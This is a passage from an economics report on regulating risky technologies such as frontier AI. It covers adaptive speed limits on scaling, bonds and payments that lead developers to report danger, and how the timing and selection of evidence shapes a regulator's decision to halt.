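where V_t(l) is society's expected payoff from scale l, given the evidence at date t, and β is the discount factor. Each l_t may depend on whatever the regulator has learnt by then. Call the best path L₁, L₂, …, L_T. Under an adaptive speed limit, the firm may choose any scale up to L_t at date t and pays nothing for it. Above L_t it faces a penalty so large that it never goes there.

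In the example, the cap is zero in the first period. It rises to full scale after an all-clear and stays at zero after a warning. The firm wants to go ahead in either case, but can do so only after an all-clear. The regulator gets 4.68, the same as it would get by running the technology itself.

When the test result comes in, the regulator has no reason to depart from the policy. Lifting the cap after a warning would bring an expected loss of 10, and keeping it after an all-clear would forgo a gain of 7.6. So the regulator must be able to enforce the cap on the firm, but no one has to hold the regulator to the policy.

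The cap can start above zero. If the evidence came only from use, and the firm could scale up by a tenth, the best path would be the small trial worked out earlier, worth 4.59. The cap would then be a tenth in the first period and rise only after a good result. American drug regulation works in a similar way. A company tests a new drug on a growing number of people, and the regulator can stop the testing at the end of each phase.

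A slow start may also give safety work more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by assuming that a dangerous technology can become safe, at a rate that falls with scale because larger systems are harder to fix. The regulator uses the solution to this revised problem as the cap, and the results below still hold.

### Why the firm's private knowledge does no harm

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no mixture of taxes, subsidies and prohibitions gives the regulator a better guarantee than the adaptive speed limit, even if the mixture depends on the regulator's own evidence and the firm's past choices. The guarantee is the regulator's expected payoff when the firm has whatever private information and convex preferences are worst for society.

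One half of the proof rests on the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator would do by running the technology itself, so no policy in the example can guarantee more than 4.68.

The other half shows that the speed limit never does worse. If the firm goes right up to the cap, society gets what direct control would have given it. If the firm stops short, let ΔU be what the firm expects to gain by staying at the lower scale, and ΔV what society would gain, both judged on the firm's information. Convexity implies that

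ΔV ≥ ΔU / g′(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. So whenever the firm prefers to hold back, society is better off if it does. In the example the slope is 1, and if p is the chance of danger as the firm sees it, ΔU = 16p − 10 and ΔV = 40p − 10. The firm holds back only when p is above 62.5 percent, by which point the regulator, whose cutoff without a further test is 25 percent, would have stopped long before.

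The difficult step concerns a firm whose prospects look good today but which holds back so that it will still be small if bad news arrives later. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last date to show that the same inequality holds for everything that follows from the firm's choice, including the option value of staying small.

Private knowledge can therefore raise society's payoff under the cap but never lower it below the guarantee. Suppose the firm privately learns whether its technology is safe before the second period. Of the 68 technologies in 100 that get an all-clear, it scales up the 64 safe ones and drops the 4 dangerous ones, since it would lose 6 on each. Without the regulator having to ask the firm anything, the regulator's payoff rises from 4.68 to 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76.

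However, the cap also stops a firm from scaling up a technology it privately knows is safe. Sixteen of the 32 technologies that get a warning are safe, and society loses 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 because firms can't scale them up. The regulator could lift the cap for any firm confident enough to go ahead, but this would also let through every firm that put the danger between 25 and 62.5 percent.

### A little learning

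Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, use the term "weak optimism" for the case where the firm has become confident enough to continue, but the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. They show that this is the worst way for an inadequately regulated firm to learn, and that it can leave society worse off than if the firm had learnt nothing.

If 80 of 100 technologies are dangerous, and a safe one is worth 10 to both the firm and society while a dangerous one is worth −6 to the firm and −30 to society, a firm that can't tell them apart expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 per technology from going ahead. It therefore stops, and society gets 0. If the firm's own checks expose 47 of the dangerous ones, 20 safe and 33 dangerous technologies remain. The firm expects 20 × 10 − 33 × 6 = +2 from those 53 together, so it goes ahead with all of them. Society gets 20 ×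 10 − 33 × 30 = −790, or −7.9 for each of the original 100. If the checks had exposed all 80 dangerous technologies, society would have gained 2 for each of the original 100.

This pattern is natural when disasters are rare. Each month without one rules out some of the ways a technology could be dangerous, so the firm grows more confident, but never as confident as society needs it to be. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this point to AI companies, quoting Altman's view that gradual release makes AI safe because developers learn from experience. Their argument shows that learning along the way is a poor substitute for a limit, though not that gradual release is a mistake.

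The losses can be very large even if the firm and society differ only a little. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's illustrations, consumption rises or falls exponentially with the scale of the technology, society has a risk aversion of 2 (the γ in Jones's model), and the regulator relies on a tax proportional to scale. As larger scales become possible, society's worst-case loss levels off if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without bound if it is 1.4.

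A tax is still a serious alternative to a cap. Suppose the regulator in the main example charges 6 for going ahead after a warning. The firm then goes ahead only if 10 − 16p is more than 6, or p is below 25 percent, which is the regulator's cutoff. The tax is better than the cap because it lets through the safe technologies that the firm has privately identified. But the regulator has to know the firm's payoffs to set the right tax. If the firm stood to gain 20 from a safe technology, going ahead at a 50 percent chance of danger would be worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 − 6 = +1 after tax. It would pay the tax and go ahead, at an expected cost to society of 10, whereas the cap would stop both firms.

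It is harder to say how much a regulator gives up for this protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that it never gives up very much. If the regulator learns quickly, the cap soon moves to about the right level. If it learns slowly and is unsure enough about the firm, it would impose a hard limit at some level even if it weighed every possibility by its probability. The second half of this argument is weak, because that limit could be far above the one that is best in the worst case. A regulator that learnt slowly about a safe technology could hold it back for a long time.

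### From a quota to a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo changed the policy considerably as they developed it. In the first version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, from September 2024, the regulator begins with a fixed view of the danger and also wants revenue. It gets its best guarantee by charging the firm a single fee to take part, then no further tax up to a hard quota. The fee equals the gain the firm expects given the initial evidence. Because the fee transfers that gain to the regulator, the quota maximises the combined gain of the firm and society.

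In the numerical example the sum is (10 − 16p) + (10 − 40p), which is positive whenever the danger, p, is below about 36 percent. A regulator that wanted the revenue would therefore license a technology with a danger of 30 percent, for example, even though society loses on average at that level. In the rewritten paper of November 2025, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave revenue out of the regulator's main aims because a government can return a tax. The limit then goes where society alone would want it.

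The 2024 version already let the quota change with the regulator's beliefs, and the 2025 version added the argument that the regulator would keep to it. In the main models of both, evidence comes only from scaling up, so no one learns anything by waiting. The regulator therefore has reason to limit how far the firm scales up, but not to slow it down. If evidence can also arrive with time, the regulator needs a separate cap for each date, which makes the quota a speed limit.

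### Why the regulator keeps to it

The regulator in the example would keep to its cap, which was easy to check because the firm had no private information. If the firm knows more than the regulator, its actions are also evidence, and the regulator may want to change the policy in response. A policy passes Koh and Sanguanmoo's test for time-consistency if no replacement ever becomes better in every case. The test applies even after events that the policy is supposed to prevent, and it treats past taxes as sunk.

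A policy can fail in three ways. A firm may stop early in the hope that the regulator will offer it easier terms to resume. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that monopolists struggle to keep a price high if buyers expect them to cut it later. The regulator may also learn, by watching the firm, that it is not one of the kinds the policy was meant to guard against. Or the technology may grow until nobody can undo it, which leaves little reason to restrict it.

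Under the speed limit, the firm gains nothing by stopping early. By the inequality above, a regulator that sees the firm stop short of the cap can infer that it would also want to stop if it knew what the firm knows, so it has no reason to offer easier terms. If the firm is still scaling up below the cap, the regulator learns little more than that the firm is not certain of danger. If the cap is holding the firm back, the firm may be only weakly optimistic, which is reason enough to keep the cap. The technology's growth is not a problem either, because the regulator calculates the best path from whatever scale the firm has reached.

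The second theorem applies when there are finitely many possible scales. The adaptive speed limit is then the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against every way the firm might learn and every convex preference it might have. Policies that differ only by a payment that affects nobody's choices count as the same.

This is a weaker kind of time-consistency than the one the report began with. The cap meets this standard as long as no replacement is better in every case, but a regulator with a definite opinion of the firm may still want to lift it. Suppose a warning has come in, and the regulator thinks the firm knows the truth with probability r and otherwise knows nothing more than the regulator. If the regulator lifts the cap, an informed firm goes ahead only when the technology is safe, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. An uninformed firm goes ahead regardless, which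 is worth −10. Lifting the cap looks better than keeping it if r is above two thirds.

Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their definition is weak, and add that a regulator who judges by the worst case would also keep to the limit. Many regulators probably don't judge that way. Officials who have worked with a company for years and come to trust its engineers are likely to put r quite high. They could have written that trust into the rule at the start, but that would have been a different rule, without this speed limit's guarantee.

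### Rewards and penalties below the cap

The speed limit does not interfere with the firm below the cap, and the second theorem depends on this. Many other policies offer the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that they all have a hard cap in the same place, and that under each the firm can expect to pay no more for going up to the cap than for stopping short. But these other policies may penalise a firm for stopping short or, equivalently, reward it for going up to the cap.

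Suppose the regulator promises 8 to a firm that scales up after an all-clear. A firm that has privately discovered the danger would lose 6 by scaling up, but the reward turns that into a gain of 2, so it scales up and society loses 30. The guarantee is still 4.68, because a firm with no private information would have scaled up anyway. But when the firm knows the truth, the regulator now gets 4.68 instead of the 5.76 it would have got with the plain cap.

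When the reward comes due, the regulator would prefer to withdraw it. Withdrawing it changes the outcome only if it leads a firm to hold back, which is what the regulator would want in those cases. A firm that understands this won't rely on the reward. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this argument repeatedly, working backwards from the last date and the largest scale and removing each reward or penalty in turn, until none is left below the cap.

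Over the past decade, many regulators have offered rewards of this kind by setting up "sandboxes" in which financial firms can try new products under lighter rules. A retrospective by Allen found that some regulators became sponsors of the firms they admitted and helped harmful products spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite this as a case of a subsidy making firms less responsive to bad news.

A tax on scaling up below the cap has a different defect. It spoils the guarantee from the start. Suppose a firm receives only a twentieth of society's gains and losses. After an all-clear, going ahead is worth 7.6 to society but only 0.38 to the firm. A tax of 1 would stop the firm from going ahead, and society would lose the benefit of a technology that had passed its test.

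### What can still break the limit

The theorems hold for almost any firm, but they assume a single regulator across both periods. Suppose a successor takes office between the two periods and counts the harm as 8 instead of 30. After a warning, the successor values going ahead at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1 and lifts the cap. The firm, which wanted to go ahead all along, then scales up, even though nobody has learnt anything that the first regulator hadn't planned for. Any successor who counts the harm as less than 10 would do the same.

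The policy is then worth 1.8 by the first regulator's own measure, less than the 3.8 from letting the firm scale up at once. If the first regulator sees more than a 31 percent chance of such a successor, it shouldn't impose the pause unless it can bind whoever comes next. The speed limit removes the need for a promise only while the regulators making the two decisions share the same aims. An election or new appointment that changes those aims brings back the problem Strotz described.

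Investment can undo the limit even if the regulator's aims stay the same. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology that nobody has scaled up is always worth 0 to society, but the cap doesn't stop firms from building data centres to use once it rises. In the earlier calculation, investment made stopping worth −12, so a regulator would lift the cap after a warning and accept −10. The regulator could avoid this by capping data centres too, much as Kydland and Prescott wanted a law against building on the flood plain. But it would then hold back computing power that firms could have used for harmless purposes, and it would have to act well before anyone had built anything dangerous.

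A rival abroad has a similar effect, because a developer beyond the regulator's reach lowers the value of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo can account for a race among firms that all face the same cap, since the race only makes each firm behave as if it were less cautious, but they leave international coordination for later work.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them. Their theorems provide no argument for a low cap today. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because people have learned a great deal from continued scaling and it has not caused significant harm.

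Enforcement may be the most demanding of these assumptions, because the model makes the penalty for exceeding the cap infinite. In the example, the firm expects 12.92 if it ignores the cap and scales up at once, and 0.9 × (0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 6) = 5.54 if it complies. The expected fine therefore has to exceed about 7.4. If the regulator has only an even chance of catching the firm, the fine has to exceed about 14.8, more than the firm expects to earn from the technology altogether. A company that has staked everything on the technology may be unable to pay that. The fine also comes after the firm has scaled up and can't reverse it.

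## Contracts that lead a developer to report danger and stop

The adaptive speed limit uses only evidence that the regulator can see. The developer often sees a warning first, because it builds the system and runs the early tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that the developer has little incentive to report its beliefs honestly, because it would often still want to go ahead. A regulator that wants this information has to make reporting worthwhile for the developer.

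Economists call this a dynamic contracting problem. A principal (here the governing body) depends over time on an agent (here the developer) who knows more than the principal and whose effort the principal can't observe. The principal may also rewrite the terms after hearing what the agent knows, and an agent who foresees this may keep quiet.

Most of the theory comes from work on factories, oil wells and research grants. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their own results to AI, but the proposals for developer bonds, payments for stopping and safe harbours for disclosure are extrapolations from the other work.

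### A bond or a payment

Suppose a developer has seen a warning and can earn 5 by hiding it, but the body will find out with probability 0.4. Before the test, the developer deposited a bond of B, which it loses only if the body catches it hiding something. Hiding is worth 5 − 0.4B on average and reporting is worth 0, so the bond deters hiding if B is at least 12.5.

This assumes that a developer who is caught loses only the bond. If it loses the 5 as well, hiding is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4B, and a bond of 7.5 is enough. If outside evaluators working inside the company raised the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8, the original bond of 12.5 could fall to 6.25. If the chance were only 0.1, the bond would have to be 50, and many developers could not lock away that much. A bond still has one advantage over a fine, which is that it can't go unpaid because the developer puts up the money in advance.

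The body could instead pay for a report, and without a bond the payment has to be at least 5. It should pay only for a warning that it can confirm, since otherwise any developer whose project is worth less than 5 could gain by inventing one. If the body combines a payment of R with a bond of B, they deter the developer from hiding danger when R + 0.4B is at least 5, so a payment of 2 needs a bond of 7.5.

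Paying for bad news can make sense. *Rewarding failure* (2024) shows that a principal may do best to reward failure as well as success when it can't observe the agent's effort or initial estimate of the project. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, finds that the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build artificial general intelligence, although the contract is meant to encourage the search for new approaches, not to stop it.

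The promise to pay is the one the body will be most tempted to break. Once the developer has reported, the body can halt and avoid an expected loss of 10 whether or not it pays the 5, so it has a reason to refuse. A developer that sees only an even chance of being paid will want a promise of 10, which makes refusing even more attractive. A body that expects to deal with other developers later has some reason to pay, but an outgoing government may not care much about that.

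When the body catches a developer hiding a warning, it is usually glad to keep the bond, unless the loss would ruin a company on which the government relies. The difficulty is with honest developers. If the body holds the money itself, it saves 12.5 by finding a pretext not to return it. Let x be the chance that a developer loses the bond after an honest report. Reporting is then worth −xB, and the bond has to be at least

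5 / (0.4 − x).

If x is 0.1, the bond rises to about 16.7. If x is 0.4 or more, no bond is large enough, because an honest developer is at least as likely to lose its money as one that hides danger. It would be safer for an independent trustee to hold the bond and for a court to decide whether the developer hid anything.

A trustee could also hold the payment, but then the developer may be the one to breach the contract. *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) describes a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy, in which a seller trades large volumes at high prices early on and then breaches the contract. A developer could similarly collect 5 for stopping and then quietly resume development.

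Protected revenue addresses this by spreading the payment out. A contract that pays 0.5 at the start of each period for as long as the halt lasts is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The government might promise to buy services that run on the developer's existing models. The developer loses the rest of the income if it restarts, and the body has a reason to keep paying while it fears a restart. That reason weakens once the developer's teams have broken up, so the later instalments still need legal protection.

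### When a report tightens the terms

A developer may also fear what the body will do with a report later. In a planned economy, a factory that beats its target shows the planner that it can manage a higher one. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who cannot commit to a firm's future terms and revises them after seeing its performance. Firms hold back output to avoid more demanding terms later, which is known as the ratchet effect.

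Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove that under short-term contracts, no first-period scheme, however generous, leads all firms to reveal how able they are. A firm that reveals its exact ability lets the principal take all of its surplus in the next period. If it passes for a slightly less able firm, it loses almost nothing now and keeps some surplus later. Every firm but the least able has this incentive, so firms of different ability end up performing alike. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, find that in relationships that may last indefinitely, the employer ends up offering everyone the same contract if both sides are very patient and productive workers are rare.

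Suppose an AI developer finds a minor flaw and expects that reporting it will lead to extra testing that costs 4 in the next period. Reporting then costs the developer 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, even if the body imposes no fine or halt. The developer also has a reason to hide its strengths. If it shows that it can evaluate a system thoroughly in a week, next year's rules may require such an evaluation of every system it builds.

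A safe harbour is a promise not to use a disclosure against the party that made it. If the body promised not to halt after a warning, keeping the promise would mean an expected loss of 10, so the body would probably break it. If it promised only not to fine the developer for what it disclosed, it would lose at most the fine by keeping the promise. Even that promise could become difficult to keep after an accident, when the disclosure may be the best evidence against the company and the public wants someone punished. A legal immunity that courts apply would be harder to withdraw. The developer still loses 5 from the halt itself, so the safe harbour has to come with a bond or a payment.

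The body can avoid the ratchet effect without freezing all of its rules. Salanie and Rey (1996) show that short-term contracts may be as efficient as long-term ones if the two sides can renegotiate them, whereas a fresh contract in each period can fail because of the ratchet effect. The existing terms have to stand unless both sides agree to change them. A developer might reasonably be allowed to veto new reporting duties or penalties, but it should not be able to veto a halt.

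### Why the direction of the bias matters

The body can sometimes learn the right time to halt without a bond, a payment or a binding promise. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a principal who chooses when to take a one-time step. An agent knows more about the right time, but wants the step taken earlier or later than the principal does. In one example, a chief executive decides when to close a plant. The plant's manager knows its prospects better, but wants to delay the closure because it would mean having to move.

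If the agent prefers to act later than the principal does, the principal can often do as well by keeping the decision and listening to the agent as it would under the best binding rule. Horner and Skrzypacz explain why with a simple model, which also applies to an AI halt. Suppose the right date to halt is equally likely to be any time in the next ten months. The developer (the agent) knows the date but wants to halt two months later. In month 5 it recommends a halt. The body that decides (the principal) can work out that the right date was month 3, but it cannot go back, so its best option is to halt at once. The developer knows that the body will follow its advice, so it recommends a halt at the time it prefers.

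If the developer has recommended nothing by month 8, the right date must be between months 6 and 10, so the body halts in month 8, the average of that range. If the loss from a mistake is the square of the error in months, the average loss under this arrangement is 2.9, compared with 8.3 if the body ignored the developer and always halted in month 5.

The result fails when the agent wants to act early, as a developer seeking permission to release a system usually does. Suppose the developer wants to release two months before the right date. If it recommends release in month 5, the body infers that the right date is month 7 and waits. The developer foresees this and has a reason to exaggerate how ready the system is, so the body discounts what it says. With simple one-way advice, the body can at best learn whether the right date falls before or after month 9, which leaves an average loss of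 6.1.

A body that could bind itself would reduce the cost of a release decision to 2.9 as well, by forbidding release for the first two months and then letting the developer choose the date. But it would usually want to break this promise as soon as the developer chose, because waiting would still be possible and better. A body that cannot bind itself can therefore trust a developer's advice to stop more than its advice to release.

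The developer still advises stopping two months late, which may be too long. If the system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the delay adds an almost 10 percent chance of one. If the developer wants to halt at least five months late, the body should ignore its advice and halt in month 5. The model also leaves out punishment. A recommendation in month 5 reveals that the developer has kept quiet since month 3. If the body punishes that silence, the developer may say nothing until the body halts in month 8. A safe harbour should therefore also cover late reports, though the body will find that promise hard to keep when the delay has done harm.

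### A trial with a deadline

Advice may be unnecessary if the developer's decision to stop reveals what it knows. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo 2016) studies a principal who lets an agent try out a risky project. A good project produces successes at random times, on average λ a year, and a bad one never does. The agent starts with a private estimate p of the chance that the project is good. Until the first success, p falls according to dp/dt = −λp(1 − p), as the chance of disaster does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

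Each side would stop when p reaches its own cutoff,

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the discount rate and η is the net gain from running a good project divided by the cost of running it. The agent has the larger η, so it wants to carry on for longer.

This could describe a restricted trial of a new AI system, where a success is a convincing demonstration that its safeguards work. Let λ be 0.4, r be 0.1, and η be 4 for the developer and 1 for the body. The developer would stop when the chance that the system is good falls to about 5 percent, and the body would stop at about 17 percent. The body knows only that the developer's initial estimate of this chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 80 percent.

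Guo's solution is a sliding deadline. The developer may stop at any time before the deadline and must stop when it arrives, but a success extends the deadline. In this example, the first deadline should be four years away.

| Developer's initial estimate | Body would stop after | Developer would stop after | Trial ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 20% | 0.6 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
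| 50% | 4.0 years | 7.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 80% | 7.5 years | 11.0 years | 4.0 years |

*Length of the trial if there is no success*

Pessimistic developers run the trial for longer than the body would like, and the most optimistic have to stop too soon, but the body has no reason to change the rule along the way. If a developer gives up early, the trial has already run for longer than the body would have wanted had it known what the developer knew. A developer that carries on can't be among the most pessimistic. After three years, developers who initially put the chance that their system is good below about 14 percent have dropped out, and the body puts that chance at 21 percent for a remaining system, which is high enough to continue. After four years the chance has fallen to 17 percent, and the body wants to stop.

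A developer that started at 80 percent will ask for more time, and the body would agree if it knew the developer's estimate. But every developer still in the trial would say the same. Guo proves that the deadline is time-consistent under a condition on how the developer's possible estimates are distributed, which this example satisfies. The result depends on the developer wanting to continue for longer than the body does. Horner and Skrzypacz note that if the developer wants to stop sooner, the best contract is no longer time-consistent.

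In Guo's model, the principal cannot make payments. Halac and colleagues (2016) allow payments in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*. They find that the principal can sell the project to the agent and promise to buy back the project's output at prices set in advance for each date. A government could offer to buy safe AI systems on similar terms, but it would again owe money after it had learnt what it wanted to know.

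The sliding deadline works because a period without news is a bad sign. When the danger is a rare disaster, each month without one makes the developer more confident, so it doesn't drop out. The sliding deadline therefore suits a trial in which the developer has to demonstrate safety to continue. It is a poor guide to a trial that runs until something goes wrong, especially because a bad project in Guo's model wastes resources but never causes a disaster.

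### Progress reports and missed deadlines

A deadline does not ensure that the developer works on safety in the meantime. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent running it can see the first, and the agent can divert the project's funds to its own purposes. For an AI developer, the first breakthrough might be a promising safeguard and the second a finished system that passes an outside test. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, often about the status of a project.

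With a single deadline, an agent that has made no progress near the end is unlikely to achieve both breakthroughs in time, so it stops trying and diverts the money. If the principal asks whether the agent has made progress and would cancel the project after a "no", the agent will falsely say "yes".

Severance pay can remove a developer's reason to lie. Suppose four months remain, the project costs 1 a month to fund, and the developer gains 0.5 a month by diverting the money. A severance payment of 2 makes an honest "no" worth as much to the developer as a false "yes", and it saves the body the 4 it would have spent on funding.

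Green and Taylor's best contract replaces the severance payment with probation. At a first, soft deadline, a developer that reports the first breakthrough gets a fixed time to finish, say 12 months. A developer that reports no breakthrough goes on probation, and each month the body has a one-in-twelve chance of cancelling the project. If the developer reports a breakthrough before the project is cancelled, it still gets the full 12 months.

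A false "yes" would let the developer divert 0.5 a month for 12 months, which is worth 6. Probation lasts 12 months on average if no breakthrough comes, so diverting money throughout it is also worth 6, and the developer gains nothing by lying. A reward for finishing the project gives the developer a reason to work rather than divert the money. Probation also gives the project another chance to succeed, whereas the severance payment would have ended it.

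It is much less clear that the body would go through with a cancellation. Green and Taylor assume that the principal can bind itself to every term. It needs to, because everyone in their model knows that the project is worth finishing, so the principal would rather continue even when the random draw falls on cancellation. In a related model of projects that suffer setbacks, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor who cannot commit to cancelling at random gives the contractor more time. The promise of severance is no more reliable, because the body would owe the payment to a developer that had just admitted to having nothing to show.

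A missed safety deadline may be different, because it can be evidence of danger. In the numerical example, a body that still put the danger at 20 percent would grant an extension. It would prefer to stop only if the missed deadline raised its estimate above its cutoff of 25 percent, which requires a dangerous technology to be at least a third more likely than a safe one to miss the deadline. If developers miss deadlines mainly because they are short of staff or have planned badly, the body will learn little about the danger from a missed deadline and will probably grant an extension.

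## Who controls the evidence and when it is released

Whoever tests an AI system can influence a decision to halt without lying, by choosing which tests to run, what counts as a warning and when to publish the results. Information design is the study of what evidence to produce and when to release it, given how the receiver will act on it. *Dynamic Information Design* (Farhadi and Teneketzis, 2020) traces the field's main technique to game theorists who worked in the context of the US-Soviet arms limitation talks.

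### When advice is worth obeying

A body should follow a recommendation only if doing so is its best choice, given how the adviser decides what to recommend. In the numerical example, the body halts if it puts the chance of danger at 25 percent or more, and its initial estimate is 20 percent. Suppose a cautious adviser, who always prefers a halt, can find out whether the technology is dangerous and announces beforehand the rule it will use for recommending a halt. If it recommended a halt whatever it found, the body would learn nothing from the recommendation, so its estimate would stay at 20 percent and it would go ahead.

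The adviser does better by recommending a halt for all 20 dangerous technologies out of 100 and for 60 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 80 technologies it recommends halting, exactly 25 percent are dangerous, so the body halts them. The body knows the other 20 are safe and goes ahead with them. The adviser gets a halt 80 percent of the time, although only 20 percent of the technologies are dangerous. The body averages 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as if it had gone ahead with no advice, whereas full honesty would have given it 0.8 × 10 = 8. The body is right to follow each recommendation, but it gains nothing from the advice overall.

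An eager adviser, who always prefers to continue, should reveal nothing at the start, because the body is already going ahead. If an independent warning then raises the chance of danger to 50 percent, the adviser can clear, out of 100 such technologies, all 50 safe ones and almost a third of the 50 dangerous ones. The chance of danger among those cleared is just under 25 percent, low enough for the body to go ahead with them. The body's average gain is close to the zero it would get by halting every time. The same arithmetic applies to other decisions with a cutoff, such as a regulator's approval of a drug, an example from Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025).

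These figures depend on the adviser keeping to its announced rule. Even after finding a technology safe, the cautious adviser would still like to recommend a halt, and a body that expects this will ignore its advice. As *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) explains, Kamenica and Gentzkow's original 2011 model assumes that the adviser can choose any test and always discloses the result. They also showed that the adviser needs no binding promise if its choice of test is public and others can verify the result. An evaluator could come close to this by publishing its test protocol in advance and its logs afterwards.

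*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that an adviser with verifiable evidence can do as well without a binding promise as with one, but only if the outcome doesn't depend on chance. A cautious adviser who picks 60 of the 80 safe technologies at random doesn't meet this condition.

### Thresholds and tests fixed in advance

The body can get better evidence by setting a stricter standard than it needs. Suppose that after the independent warning it announces that it will go ahead only if the chance of danger is 10 percent or less. The eager adviser can then clear all the safe technologies but only a ninth of the dangerous ones, and the body's average gain rises from about 0 to 3.3.

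The body won't want to keep to this 10 percent threshold. If the adviser brings evidence that the danger is 20 percent, going ahead is worth +2 and the body will be tempted to do so. An adviser who expects this will bring only the weaker evidence. A threshold of 25 percent is time-consistent, meaning the body would still want to keep to it once the evidence arrived, but the adviser would bring almost worthless evidence. To get useful evidence, the body has to bind itself to the 10 percent threshold. This is a good reason to write a strict threshold into law or a company's charter before any results arrive.

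The drawback is that the body may have to reject a technology it thinks worth having. With the test in the example, one all-clear after a warning lowers the probability of danger only to 20 percent. The developer would need a second all-clear, which would lower it to about 6 percent. For some dangers, no such test may exist.

An adviser can tailor its evidence this finely only if it knows the body's beliefs and cutoff. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, point out that a scheme designed for one set of beliefs can fail badly under slightly different ones. If the body halted only at 26 percent, the cautious adviser's recommendations would never persuade it to halt. An unsure adviser might therefore flag 48 safe technologies instead of 60. That would raise the share of flagged technologies that are dangerous to 29 percent and the body's gain from 2 to 3.2.

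A body gains something by being vague about its cutoff, but the advantage may not last. Li and Lin show that an adviser who deals repeatedly with the same receiver can work out the receiver's beliefs through a kind of binary search, even if the receiver tries to mislead the adviser. Vagueness also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the body has kept its promise.

The number of tests matters as much as the threshold. In the earlier example, an all-clear on a second test justified going ahead after a warning, but only on the assumption that the developer had run just one more test. If the developer can run five in private and show a single all-clear, a dangerous technology will get at least one all-clear 67 percent of the time, as before, and the chance of danger is still 40 percent. If the body thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the developer is doing this,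 it should reject the all-clear even if it is honest.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an adviser who publicly commits to one test and can then run others privately. If the person being advised is unsure enough about how many tests the adviser can run, and the adviser could gain by disclosing only some results, the adviser does worse than if it could commit to disclosing every result. A public register that lists each test before its result is known could therefore help an honest developer as well as the body that relies on the developer's evidence.

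### Warnings that arrive late

A true warning can lose most of its value if it comes late. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies an adviser who watches a situation change and decides when to reveal the change. In the main example, a worker will stop to check for email once it is likely enough that one has arrived. Someone who wants the worker to keep working controls the beep that announces new email.

Suppose an AI system in use has a 5 percent chance each month of becoming dangerous, and the body halts it once the chance that this has happened reaches 25 percent. With no news, the body halts after just under six months. If the developer reports the change at once, the body halts on the day it happens, which is after 20 months on average. But a developer who wants to continue does best to report the change truthfully after a delay of just under

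−ln(1 − p*) / λ = −ln(0.75) / 0.05 = 5.75 months,

where p* is the body's cutoff and λ is the hazard.

After the first six months, the absence of a warning means that the system had not become dangerous as of about six months earlier. The chance that it has become dangerous since then is just under 25 percent, so the body lets it run. The system now runs for almost 26 months on average and is dangerous for the last six. Every warning is true, but the body is hardly better off than if it had received no information and halted the system in month six, because running a system with a 25 percent chance of danger brings it no net benefit.

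The same approach can distort a decision to restart. In Ely's online appendix, the situation can also change back. If an AI system were halted, the developer would announce every genuine repair immediately, but would also announce some repairs that had not happened. Almost a quarter of its announcements could be false, and the body would still restart the system after each one.

Ely's receiver considers only the current chance that the situation has changed. A receiver who looks ahead may wait for better evidence, which gives the adviser another way to cause delay. In Farhadi and Teneketzis's model, a detector wants to know when something has gone wrong and is penalized for false alarms and late detection. An adviser who wants to delay detection does best to say nothing until a set date, give a deliberately unclear message on that date, and reveal the truth from then on.

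The prospect of better monitoring next year can be a reason not to halt this year. Suppose the monthly hazard is again 5 percent, and the body considers a false alarm as bad as one month of undetected danger. If it expected no information, it would halt after about a month. If the developer promises to reveal everything from the middle of the seventh month, the body will wait until then, by which time 28 percent of such systems will have become dangerous.

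### Promises of later evidence

Farhadi and Teneketzis assume that the adviser will keep its promise. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study an adviser that can't bind itself. In their model, a principal decides when to take an irreversible step. The adviser, who would prefer a later date, chooses which tests to run and when, and must disclose the results.

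If the agent can make a binding promise, its best plan is to promise full disclosure at a later date, so that the principal waits for it. If it can't, the principal will believe the offer only if their interests are close enough. An agent who always wants the principal to wait will have no reason to run a useful test when the promised date comes, so the principal ignores the offer and the agent releases evidence a little at a time. It releases nothing until the principal is about to act, then runs a test just informative enough to give some chance of a further delay, and the principal gains nothing from these tests.

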